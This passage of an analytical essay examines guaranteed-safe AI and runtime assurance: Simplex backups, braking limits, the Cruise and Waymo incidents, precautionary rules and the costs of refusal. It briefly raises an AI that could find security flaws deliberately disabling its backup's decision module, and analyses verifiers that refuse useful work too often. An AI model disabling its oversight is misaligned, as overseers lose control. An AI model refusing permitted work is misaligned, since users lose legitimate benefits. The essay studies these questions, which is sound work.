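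Simplex works only if the backup controller can still prevent the harm after the next step. A car can brake after a bad steering command, but no backup controller can recall a published poison recipe or a program that thousands of people have copied. The only safe default for such outputs is to refuse to release them, so the verifier has to predict their full effects before release. Simplex doesn't help with the program that may hide a zero-day, unless the program runs in an environment that people can shut off before any damage spreads.

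### Backups with weaker assumptions

The run-time monitors and trustworthy backup that Dalrymple and colleagues call for would work in a similar way. In their example of a self-driving car, the main system follows a rulebook, a set of rules in which some take priority over others, in the scenarios that the designers have modelled. Outside those scenarios, the backup follows a smaller core of safety rules. Monitors check whether the assumptions about the car's surroundings still hold, and the car is supposed to act before they fail. There could be several levels of backup, with world models that assume less about the surroundings.

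Assuming less means using a larger uncertainty set. If the specification stayed the same, this could only remove admissible actions. The backup compensates by having a narrower specification. For instance, the main controller might have to obey traffic law and avoid collisions on dry roads with visible markings, while the backup only has to stop without hitting anything, but on any road. With U₁ and S₁ for the main system's uncertainty set and specification, and U₂ and S₂ for the backup's, the two requirements are:

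P_m(S₁ violated | main system) ≤ δ₁ for every m in U₁

P_m(S₂ violated | backup) ≤ δ₂ for every m in U₂, where U₂ contains U₁

The backup must at least be safe under every model in U₁, the set the designers used to certify the main system. Otherwise, under some model in U₁, the verifier rejects every action and the backup then causes an accident. But a monitor may also trigger the backup because the true model lies outside U₁, and a safety proof that assumes otherwise no longer applies. For example, a proof that a car can stop quickly on a dry road doesn't show that it can stop safely once the monitor has detected ice.

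### Braking distance as a speed limit

The backup also has to be reachable from every state that the main system may enter, and this restricts the main system. Suppose a car can see 30 metres of clear road, with a stationary obstacle possibly just beyond, and its default is to brake to a halt. At speed v and with guaranteed braking b, it needs v²/2b to stop. It must therefore keep to

v ≤ √(2 × 30 × b)

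With b = 4 m/s², the limit is 15.5 m/s, or about 56 km/h. If the road may be icy and only 0.5 m/s² of braking is guaranteed, the limit is 5.5 m/s, or about 20 km/h. A delay before the brakes act lowers both limits further.

| Guaranteed braking | Highest speed, no delay | Highest speed, half-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 21.9 m/s | 18.3 m/s |
| 4 m/s² | 15.5 m/s | 13.6 m/s |
| 2 m/s² | 11.0 m/s | 10.0 m/s |
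| 0.5 m/s² | 5.5 m/s | 5.2 m/s |

The lower speed limit applies however well the main controller drives, because the limit depends on the backup's guaranteed braking. As that guaranteed braking falls towards zero, so does the permitted speed. A wide uncertainty set can therefore make a system nearly useless by weakening its default action, even when there is no doubt about the main controller.

According to Foo's slides, the simple controller won't restrict the complex one because it can usually handle a wider range of states. This is plausible when engineers design both for the same known machine, but less plausible when the backup has to work under weaker assumptions, as in the icy road example.

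A monitor can recover some of the lost speed. If the car can reliably recognise a dry road ahead, it can drive at 15.5 m/s there and slow down before the ice. But if it discovers the ice only when it brakes, it needs 240 metres to stop and is still travelling at 14.5 m/s after 30 metres, so even a perfectly accurate alarm can come too late. The car could also keep its speed by seeing further, but at 15.5 m/s on ice it would need a clear view of 240 metres.

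Before a manoeuvre, some planners for self-driving cars already check that a fallback will remain feasible, according to the review of earlier work in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026). The paper's own framework checks further ahead, evaluating whether a high-level command leaves enough of a limited budget to complete the remaining checkpoints without entering restricted areas.

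### Staying safe after the switch

A default must also remain safe for as long as the system needs it. Hovering is a good default for a drone only while the battery lasts. If the battery lasts 20 minutes and help takes an hour, the default has to include a landing, and the drone must stay within reach of a place to land.

A stationary vehicle isn't necessarily safe. Phan, Yang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of safety for a robot in *Collision Avoidance for Mobile Robots with Limited Sensing and Limited Information*. Static safety means the robot doesn't hit stationary obstacles. Passive safety means no collision happens while the robot is moving. Passive friendly safety means the robot also leaves moving obstacles enough room to avoid it. A car that stops on a level crossing may be passively safe even if a train then hits it, because the car isn't moving when the collision happens.

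Stopping works well where a stopped machine can wait for someone to fix it, as on a laboratory floor with no other traffic. Crenshaw worked with small laboratory cars that sometimes collided because the vision software misjudged their locations. She used a Simplex design to make the software report a confidence level for each car's location, so that the system could stop any car whose location was in doubt. The software also came to report the cars correctly at least 99% of the time.

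The main controller usually has to take over again eventually. If it does so too soon, control may keep switching back and forth, which can destabilise a machine that either controller could have kept stable alone. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) suggests keeping the backup in control for a minimum time, long enough for the machine to settle. For a guaranteed-safe system, waiting isn't always enough. If the backup took over because the world model was wrong, the model will still be wrong after the machine settles, so someone has to correct it or show that the unusual conditions have passed before the main controller resumes.

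### The Cruise pullover

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. According to the recall filing published by NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, the robotaxi steered right and braked hard but still hit her. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over instead of remaining stationary. Fortune (2024) reported that she was pinned between the wheels and severely injured. Cruise said in its statement on the law firm Quinn Emanuel's review that the car dragged her about 20 feet.

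Pulling over was the car's default after such a collision, and it is a sensible one after a light side impact, because a car standing in traffic may cause another crash. It is terrible if someone is under the car. Neither default is free of risk in both situations:

| | Someone is under the car | Nobody is under the car |
|---|---|---|
| Stay where it is | The car does no further harm by moving | Another vehicle may hit it |
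| Pull over | The car drags the person | The car leaves traffic |

The car chose between two defaults using an incorrect world model. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that engineers from the consultancy Exponent found three errors behind the decision. The car failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of it had hit her, and got its own position wrong.

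So the pullover failed the requirement that a default be safe under every model in the set. Just after an unexplained collision, that set should include a model in which a person is under the car. A strict limit on harm might then rule out both pulling over and staying still, as with the two cables in the hospital ward. But the risk of staying still is easier to reduce, because the car can warn other drivers with its hazard lights, while nothing makes it safe to drive with someone underneath. The car could also stay still while a person examines the camera images, if they show what is under the car.

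The simple fix of stopping after every collision is wrong on a level crossing. The recall filing limits the defect to cases where pulling over is "not the desired post-collision response". A car with several defaults needs a rule for choosing between them, and this rule needs as much verification as the switch from the main controller.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across the city. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, reported that Waymo's driverless taxis froze in the middle of rides. Videos showed several stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

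Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights. It explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat them as four-way stops, where drivers halt and take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, but a car sometimes requests a confirmation check before it goes. The power cut caused a surge in these requests, and the resulting backlog led to delays that in some cases added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

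Waiting at a junction is a reasonable default for one car that gets a quick reply, but it stopped being acceptable when the wait was long or many cars did it at once. Suppose a support team can answer 20 requests a minute. If 30 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by ten a minute, and after half an hour a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front of the queue. The power cut made the cars all ask for help at once, much as a cold snap raises demand from every household at the same time, so a team that would be large enough for unrelated requests was too small.

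Waymo then ordered its fleet to pull over and park so it could bring the cars back to their depots in waves. It also planned an update that would let them cross such junctions "more decisively" (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). The company was therefore reducing how often cars fall back on waiting, as well as improving its emergency procedures. Reducing the waiting may be right if the checks rarely changed a car's decision, but the published explanation doesn't include how often they did.

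A default that is safe for one machine needs a separate check for a whole fleet. Switching off every charger connected to a substation protects that substation, but if a million 7-kilowatt chargers across a country switched off in the same second, demand would fall by 7,000 megawatts and the grid operator would have an emergency. The chargers should switch off in stages, even though an immediate shutdown would be safer for each substation.

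### Does the backup need a world model too?

Showing that a default action is safe requires a world model, because safety depends on the action's effects. A critic can object that this only moves the problem from the main system to its backup. If no manageable uncertainty set covers the truth for the main system, it is unclear why one would cover it for the backup. If the backup then needs its own backup, the same problem arises again, with no clear end.

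Verifying a simpler action may require knowing fewer facts. For example, Auto GCAS is a system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its default as a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up. To verify it, engineers need to know where the ground is and how the aircraft climbs, but not why the pilot was diving. Similarly, a model of a charger that is switched off doesn't have to predict the weather or what drivers want, as long as the specification counts only the heat from charging.

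The regress can stop at a default whose safety depends only on facts that people have good independent reasons to believe, but such a default may not exist. A default should be judged by how much has to be true for it to be safe, because an action that is simple to carry out may still depend on many facts. The Cruise pullover, for example, was a short, slow manoeuvre, but its safety depended on where a person was lying, how the car had hit her and where the car was.

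The backup's assumptions also have to be independent of the main system's. Suppose the main model fails on 1% of journeys, a monitor catches 99% of these failures in time, and the backup works in 99.9% of the cases where it takes over. The chance of an accident on a journey is then about 1.1 in 10,000, mostly from failures the monitor misses. If the backup relies on the same faulty camera and fails in half of the cases where it takes over, the chance rises to about 50 in 10,000. The backup might still look almost perfect when averaged over all journeys. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends different algorithms or different sensors because copies of a learned component tend to share faults.

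Physical damage can also invalidate a backup by changing how the machine responds to commands. In Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha's *RSimplex* (2018), a monitor estimates how far the machine has departed from its model, and the system can switch to the backup based on this estimate as well as at the usual boundary. The backup is a more robust controller that tolerates some faults. The design covers a class of software and physical failures, which engineers still have to specify.

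The computer that runs the backup also has to keep working. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that Simplex is safe only if the simple controller and the decision module both run correctly in every control cycle, so an operating system crash can defeat it. Sha requires that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the backup, and his group was working on putting the backup on a separate chip. This requirement is harder to meet if the complex software is an AI that can find security flaws, because a fault model for accidental bugs doesn't cover deliberate attempts to disable the decision module.

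The regress objection is weak for chargers and for cars on empty roads, where engineers can list a few physical assumptions and test them, but it is much stronger for systems that manage essential services. If a hospital network or a national grid came to depend on an AI, a verified backup would need to keep those services running, and its world model might have to be nearly as detailed as the original system's. Handing over to human operators would require enough people who still knew how to do the work, so a default that was safe in the first year could become unsafe by the tenth if nobody had practised it.

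## The cost of doing nothing

A default action that does no harm itself can still let people come to harm that the system could have prevented. Critics make this objection to Bengio's rule that an AI should reject any action that a plausible theory predicts will cause major harm. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Every plausible theory predicts that pulling the lever will kill someone, so an AI that follows the rule cannot pull it.

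Defenders reply that such an AI is acceptable, because nobody has to put it in charge of a burning aeroplane and it could still invent new technology or help design a better successor. This is a good answer as long as people can choose which jobs to give it, but it is weaker once AI systems already run hospitals and power grids, because those systems will face emergencies whether or not they are suited to handling them.

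### Which harms count

Whether a safety specification permits inaction depends on which harms it counts. For the trolley problem, three ways of counting give:

| What the specification counts | Do nothing | Pull the lever |
|---|---|---|
| All deaths | 5 | 1 |
| Deaths the system causes | 0 | 1 |
| Total deaths compared with doing nothing | 0 | −4 |

If all deaths count and the limit is zero, neither option is admissible, just as background heat alone could rule out every charging schedule at the substation. If the system instead minimises deaths, it pulls the lever. Counting all harm biases the system towards intervention, because it gives the system a reason to interfere wherever it detects harm, even on the other side of the world. People would find such a system hard to control.

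If the safety specification covers only deaths that the system causes, doing nothing always satisfies it. This biases the system towards inaction, so it would let any number of people die rather than kill one.

Comparing totals avoids both problems when the outcomes are certain, but under uncertainty a worst-case rule brings back the bias towards inaction. Suppose the system is 99% sure that one person is on the side track, but there is also a plausible theory that seven are. Pulling the lever saves four lives under the first theory and loses two under the second, so on average it saves about 3.9. Doing nothing scores 0 under both theories, because the system measures every action relative to doing nothing. A system that follows a worst-case rule therefore does nothing, because its worst score is 0 if it does nothing and −2 if it pulls the lever.

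It also matters whether the comparison is between totals or between individuals. Dalrymple's limit covers harm to people whom inaction would have spared, so it compares outcomes for individuals. In the trolley problem, the person on the side track would have lived if no one had acted, so pulling the lever breaks this limit even though it saves four lives overall.

Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition under which inaction can also cause harm. An event causes harm if its outcome is worse than a default level of wellbeing and a different event would have led to a better one. The modeller chooses the default level, on a scale from 0 to 1, to represent what is normal in the situation.

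Suppose that in the trolley problem, the outcome is worth 0.2 if five people die and 0.8 if one does. If the default is 1, where everyone survives, doing nothing causes harm because pulling the lever would have been better. Pulling the lever doesn't cause harm, because the only alternative is worse. If the default is 0.2, the outcome when nobody intervenes, neither option causes harm. The choice of default determines whether the system is allowed to do nothing. Dalrymple and colleagues call this definition of harm a starting point and concede that applying it in a complex world model would be a challenge.

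The baseline, meaning what would have happened without the AI's actions, is particularly hard to choose once people depend on the system. When a hospital has replaced its night staff with an AI, the baseline could be that the AI stops working tonight, in which case it can stop and none of the resulting deaths count against it. But if the baseline is the care the night staff used to provide, stopping counts as great harm.

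### Sunstein and Steel on precaution

Lawyers and philosophers have had a similar dispute about the precautionary principle. In *Precautions & nature*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) summarises the principle as saying that people should avoid steps that create a risk of harm and be cautious until safety is established. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* explains that the weak version applies only to serious or irreversible damage. The strong version has no such restriction and reverses the burden of proof.

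Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls the strong version of the precautionary principle "literally paralyzing", because it forbids inaction, strict regulation and everything in between, each of which creates some risk. Sunstein (2010), in *Au-delà du principe de précaution*, objects that the principle is incoherent, not that it is too cautious. Regulation creates its own risks, so the principle bans the regulation it requires.

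A regulator must decide whether to approve a new vaccine during an epidemic. The vaccine might kill up to 50 people, while the epidemic might kill 10,000 without it. A rule against any decision that might kill someone forbids both approving the vaccine and withholding it, so the admissible set is empty. If the rule counts only deaths caused by approval, it permits only inaction, and the regulator has to withhold the vaccine.

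The philosopher Daniel Steel (2014), in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, replies that the principle has many versions. Each specifies how bad the possible harm must be, how good the evidence must be, and which precaution to take. Steel requires every version to be proportional, which has two parts:

- **Consistency:** the version must not recommend against the precaution that it recommends.
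- **Efficiency:** the version must favour less costly precautions over more costly ones.

In the vaccine case, a rule against risking any death fails the consistency test, but a rule against anything that might kill more than 1,000 people passes because it forbids withholding the vaccine and allows approving it. If vaccinating only people over 60 would also keep deaths below 1,000 at a lower cost, that option would be preferable on grounds of efficiency.

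Steel's reply answers the charge of incoherence. Designers of guaranteed-safe systems could apply the same test and revise any specification that their default action fails. This would make the default admissible, but the system may still have no other admissible action.

Consistency also depends on how much evidence the rule requires. For any precaution, some far-fetched theory, like the one about the 412 cars, predicts that it will cause a catastrophe. If the rule counted such theories, every version of it would be inconsistent. One version that Steel favours excludes them by applying only when there is a scientifically plausible mechanism for a catastrophe, which makes the rule consistent but means it covers fewer possible catastrophes.

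### The paralysis argument

Most people think it is worse to cause harm than to allow it. The philosophers MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, argue that this view, combined with some facts about long-run consequences, implies that we should do as little as possible. They consider the conclusion absurd and use it to challenge theories that draw the distinction. Their argument can be set out as follows:

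1. Almost anything you do has many unforeseeable effects, some harmful and some beneficial.
2. You have no more reason to expect these harms, or these benefits, if you act than if you stay still.
3. The reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing an equal harm, and also stronger than the reasons for providing an equal benefit.
4. The reasons for providing a benefit are not much stronger than the reasons for allowing one.
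5. When you don't know what will happen, you should weigh the reasons for and against each possible outcome by its probability.
6. The unforeseeable effects matter more in total than the foreseeable ones.
7. So you should do as little as possible.

The first premise relies on how easily we affect who is born. If you drive to a shop, you slightly delay other drivers. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a delay of milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg. MacAskill and Mogensen estimate that an action that alters the timing of 700,000 days in people's lives has probably changed a conception. The new person may grow up to drive. An average American driver has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about 3 in 1,000 accidents involve a death, so the driver has roughly a 1% chance of being in a fatal one. Every generation adds more people who would not otherwise have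 existed. Some of them will kill people, and others will replace drivers who would have killed someone.

An example with invented weights shows how the other premises lead to the conclusion. Each death you cause has a weight of 2, each death you merely allow has a weight of 1, and each rescue has a weight of 1. In the example, 1,000 deaths and 1,000 rescues follow whether you go out or stay at home. If you go out, you cause them, and the total is −2,000 + 1,000 = −1,000. If you stay at home, you merely allow them, and the total is −1,000 + 1,000 = 0. Neither buying milk nor saving a child's life on the way can make up the difference.

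MacAskill and Mogensen consider several objections, including that people needn't worry about consequences they can't foresee. They reply that this can't mean ignoring every outcome whose probability is below some fixed threshold, because a risk small enough to ignore when it threatens one person may be unacceptable when it threatens a million.

An arms dealer who sells to a murderous dictator is clearly involved in the killings, even if a competitor would have made the sale. This example counts against another objection, that you don't do harm if it comes about through other people's free choices.

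A third objection is that driving to the shop is fair to everyone because it makes nobody worse off in expectation. MacAskill and Mogensen respond by imagining an ambulance whose AI will run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a greater number of patients on board. They think it would be wrong to use this ambulance even if it made every resident safer.

The objection that I find most damaging to premise 2 and the conclusion concerns staying still.

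Staying still can do harm. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone who can't breathe under your weight, you kill that person by not moving. MacAskill and Mogensen admit they aren't fully confident the argument requires immobility, but they think such cases are unusual, and that any other way of minimising the harm you do would be almost as unattractive.

Their own solution is to aim every action at improving the long-run future, for example by reducing the risk of human extinction. An action's unforeseeable effects then no longer automatically outweigh its purpose. This would be extremely demanding, and it may not work. *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument, and Altruistic Longtermism* discusses the view that harming people is permissible if the benefits are large enough relative to the harm, as when killing one person saves billions. But if someone's work for the future leads to 1,100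 rescues for every 1,000 deaths, the ratio is only 1.1, which is far too low for most people who hold this view.

An AI with a literal specification against causing harm would face the same problem. If the scheduler charges a car an hour later, the owner may leave home later, which changes the traffic, and someone may eventually die who would otherwise have lived. Over a century, the probability of at least one such death could be close to 1 for any schedule. Dalrymple's limit on harm to people who would otherwise have been unharmed would then rule out every schedule that differs from doing nothing.

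Designers could instead limit how much the system raises any particular person's risk. Nobody can tell who will benefit or suffer from a slight change in traffic, so the schedule would pass unless the uncertainty set contains a theory that predicts who will be harmed. But this specification would also permit the ambulance, so anyone who objects to the ambulance would need to add a rule against it.

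### A break-even calculation

Even if refusing an action harms nobody, it can mean giving up a benefit. Suppose an AI proposes an action worth 100. A failure would cost 1,000,000, and the probability of failure, p, is somewhere between 0.000001 and 0.001. Refusing is worth 0, and the expected value of acting is:

100 − 1,000,000p

This is zero when p is 0.0001, the break-even point.

| Failure probability | Expected value of acting | Better choice |
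|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 99 | Act |
| 0.00001 | 90 | Act |
| 0.0001 | 0 | Either |
| 0.001 | −900 | Refuse |

A system that follows a worst-case rule assumes the highest probability and refuses to act. If p is 0.001, refusing is right, because a million such actions would bring in 100 million but cause about 1,000 failures costing 1 billion. If p is 0.000001, refusing a million times gives up 100 million to avoid about one failure costing 1 million. The interval includes both values, so it isn't enough to determine which choice is better.

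The system would often refuse under other decision rules too. If p must be at one end of the interval or the other, a Bayesian should act only if the chance of the higher value is below about 10%. Under minimax regret, the system also refuses if the choice is all or nothing, because the greatest possible regret is 900 from acting and 99 from refusing. If it can approve a share of many similar actions, it approves about 10% of them under minimax regret.

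A robust constraint with a fixed limit on harm is less flexible because it ignores benefits. If the action were worth 2,000, acting would have an expected gain of at least 1,000 at every probability in the interval. A constraint that limits p to 0.0001 would still rule out the action. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* raises problems for precautionary rules that can conflict with cost–benefit analysis in this way.

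The break-even point stays the same if the 100 is a harm that refusing would allow, such as an untreated illness. A specification that counts only the harm the AI causes leaves this harm out.

Testing could settle the matter. About 30,000 trials without a failure would give 95% confidence that p is below 0.0001. If p is really 0.000001, the action has a 97% chance of passing them all without a failure. But the trials must take place where a failure would do little damage, because if p is 0.001, the first failure will probably come within about 1,000 trials.

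### Pressure to bypass the system

People may respond to a system that refuses too often by switching off its safeguards. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of a safety measure, or "safety tax", gives developers an incentive to disregard it. They argue that guaranteed-safe AI could reduce this incentive by spreading the cost over time. Once researchers have good specifications and verification methods, checking each new system should be much cheaper, whereas developers who rely on testing have to repeat a thorough set of tests for every system.

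This argument accounts for the cost of verification but not the cost of refusals. If a verifier costs 1 million and developers use it for 100 systems, it costs 10,000 per system. But if one of those systems refuses 10,000 useful actions a day, each worth 100, its users lose 1 million a day, no matter how little the verifier cost.

An operator under this pressure could loosen the limit until the system starts doing useful work, reasoning that all the likely theories predict no major harm. If each override of the verifier has a 0.001 probability of failure, the operator has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure in 100 overrides. The operator may then conclude that the verifier was too cautious, even though each override had an expected value of −900.

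A safety pledge by the AI developer Anthropic is analogous, though it involved no verifier or uncertainty set. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this pledge with a more conditional policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

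Anthropic still commits to delaying highly capable models in some circumstances, such as when it has a significant lead and can't make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. In April, the company clarified that it also remains free to pause when the policy doesn't require it to (Anthropic, 2026).

When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) cited not only competition but also a political climate hostile to regulation, safeguards that one company might find impossible to implement alone, and uncertainty about whether its models had crossed the thresholds. Firstpost reported that the company had mentioned "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought that blaming competitive pressure was an oversimplification but didn't seem wrong. He added that many outsiders saw the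 change as a broken commitment.

Anthropic had already implemented an earlier set of safeguards at what it considered a reasonable cost, and it changed the pledge before the more demanding ones were required. In the new policy, Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it describes, with one developer pausing while others race ahead, had not yet arisen. People who promise to stop can therefore drop the promise before they have to keep it, if they expect to lose too much by stopping. This is only weak evidence about guaranteed-safe AI, since a hospital or grid operator may face less competition and stricter regulation than an AI developer.

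### When refusal is right

The case for refusal is much stronger when a failure would be irreversible, because the loss includes everything that people could have done afterwards. If the loss in the break-even example rises from 1 million to 1 billion, the break-even probability falls to 0.0000001, which is below the entire interval. Refusing is then better at every possible value of p, so the worst-case rule gives the same answer as an expected-value calculation. Bengio proposed his rule with such cases in mind, where a confident mistake could end humanity.

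Refusing also gives up less when there is a good alternative. Suppose an engineer can safely provide 95 of the 100 units of benefit. Refusing the AI's action then gives up only 5 units, and with the original loss from failure, the break-even probability falls to 0.000005. Acting is still better at the bottom of the interval, but by at most 4 units.

Waiting can also be a good alternative. If p is equally likely to be at either end of the interval, acting now has an expected value of about −400. If a year of research would reveal the true value of p and the benefit would still be available, waiting and then acting only if p is low has an expected value of about 50, before subtracting the expense of the research and any losses from the delay. Waiting a year doesn't work when the benefit would be gone by then, as with treatment for a patient who will die within a week.

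An alternative can also be more dangerous than the refused action. If users take their refused requests to an unguarded AI with a failure probability of 0.01, refusing makes failures more likely. Developers should be wary of this argument because any of them can say that a competitor would have supplied the same thing. The argument justifies acting only if there is evidence that many users do go elsewhere and that the systems they turn to are more dangerous.
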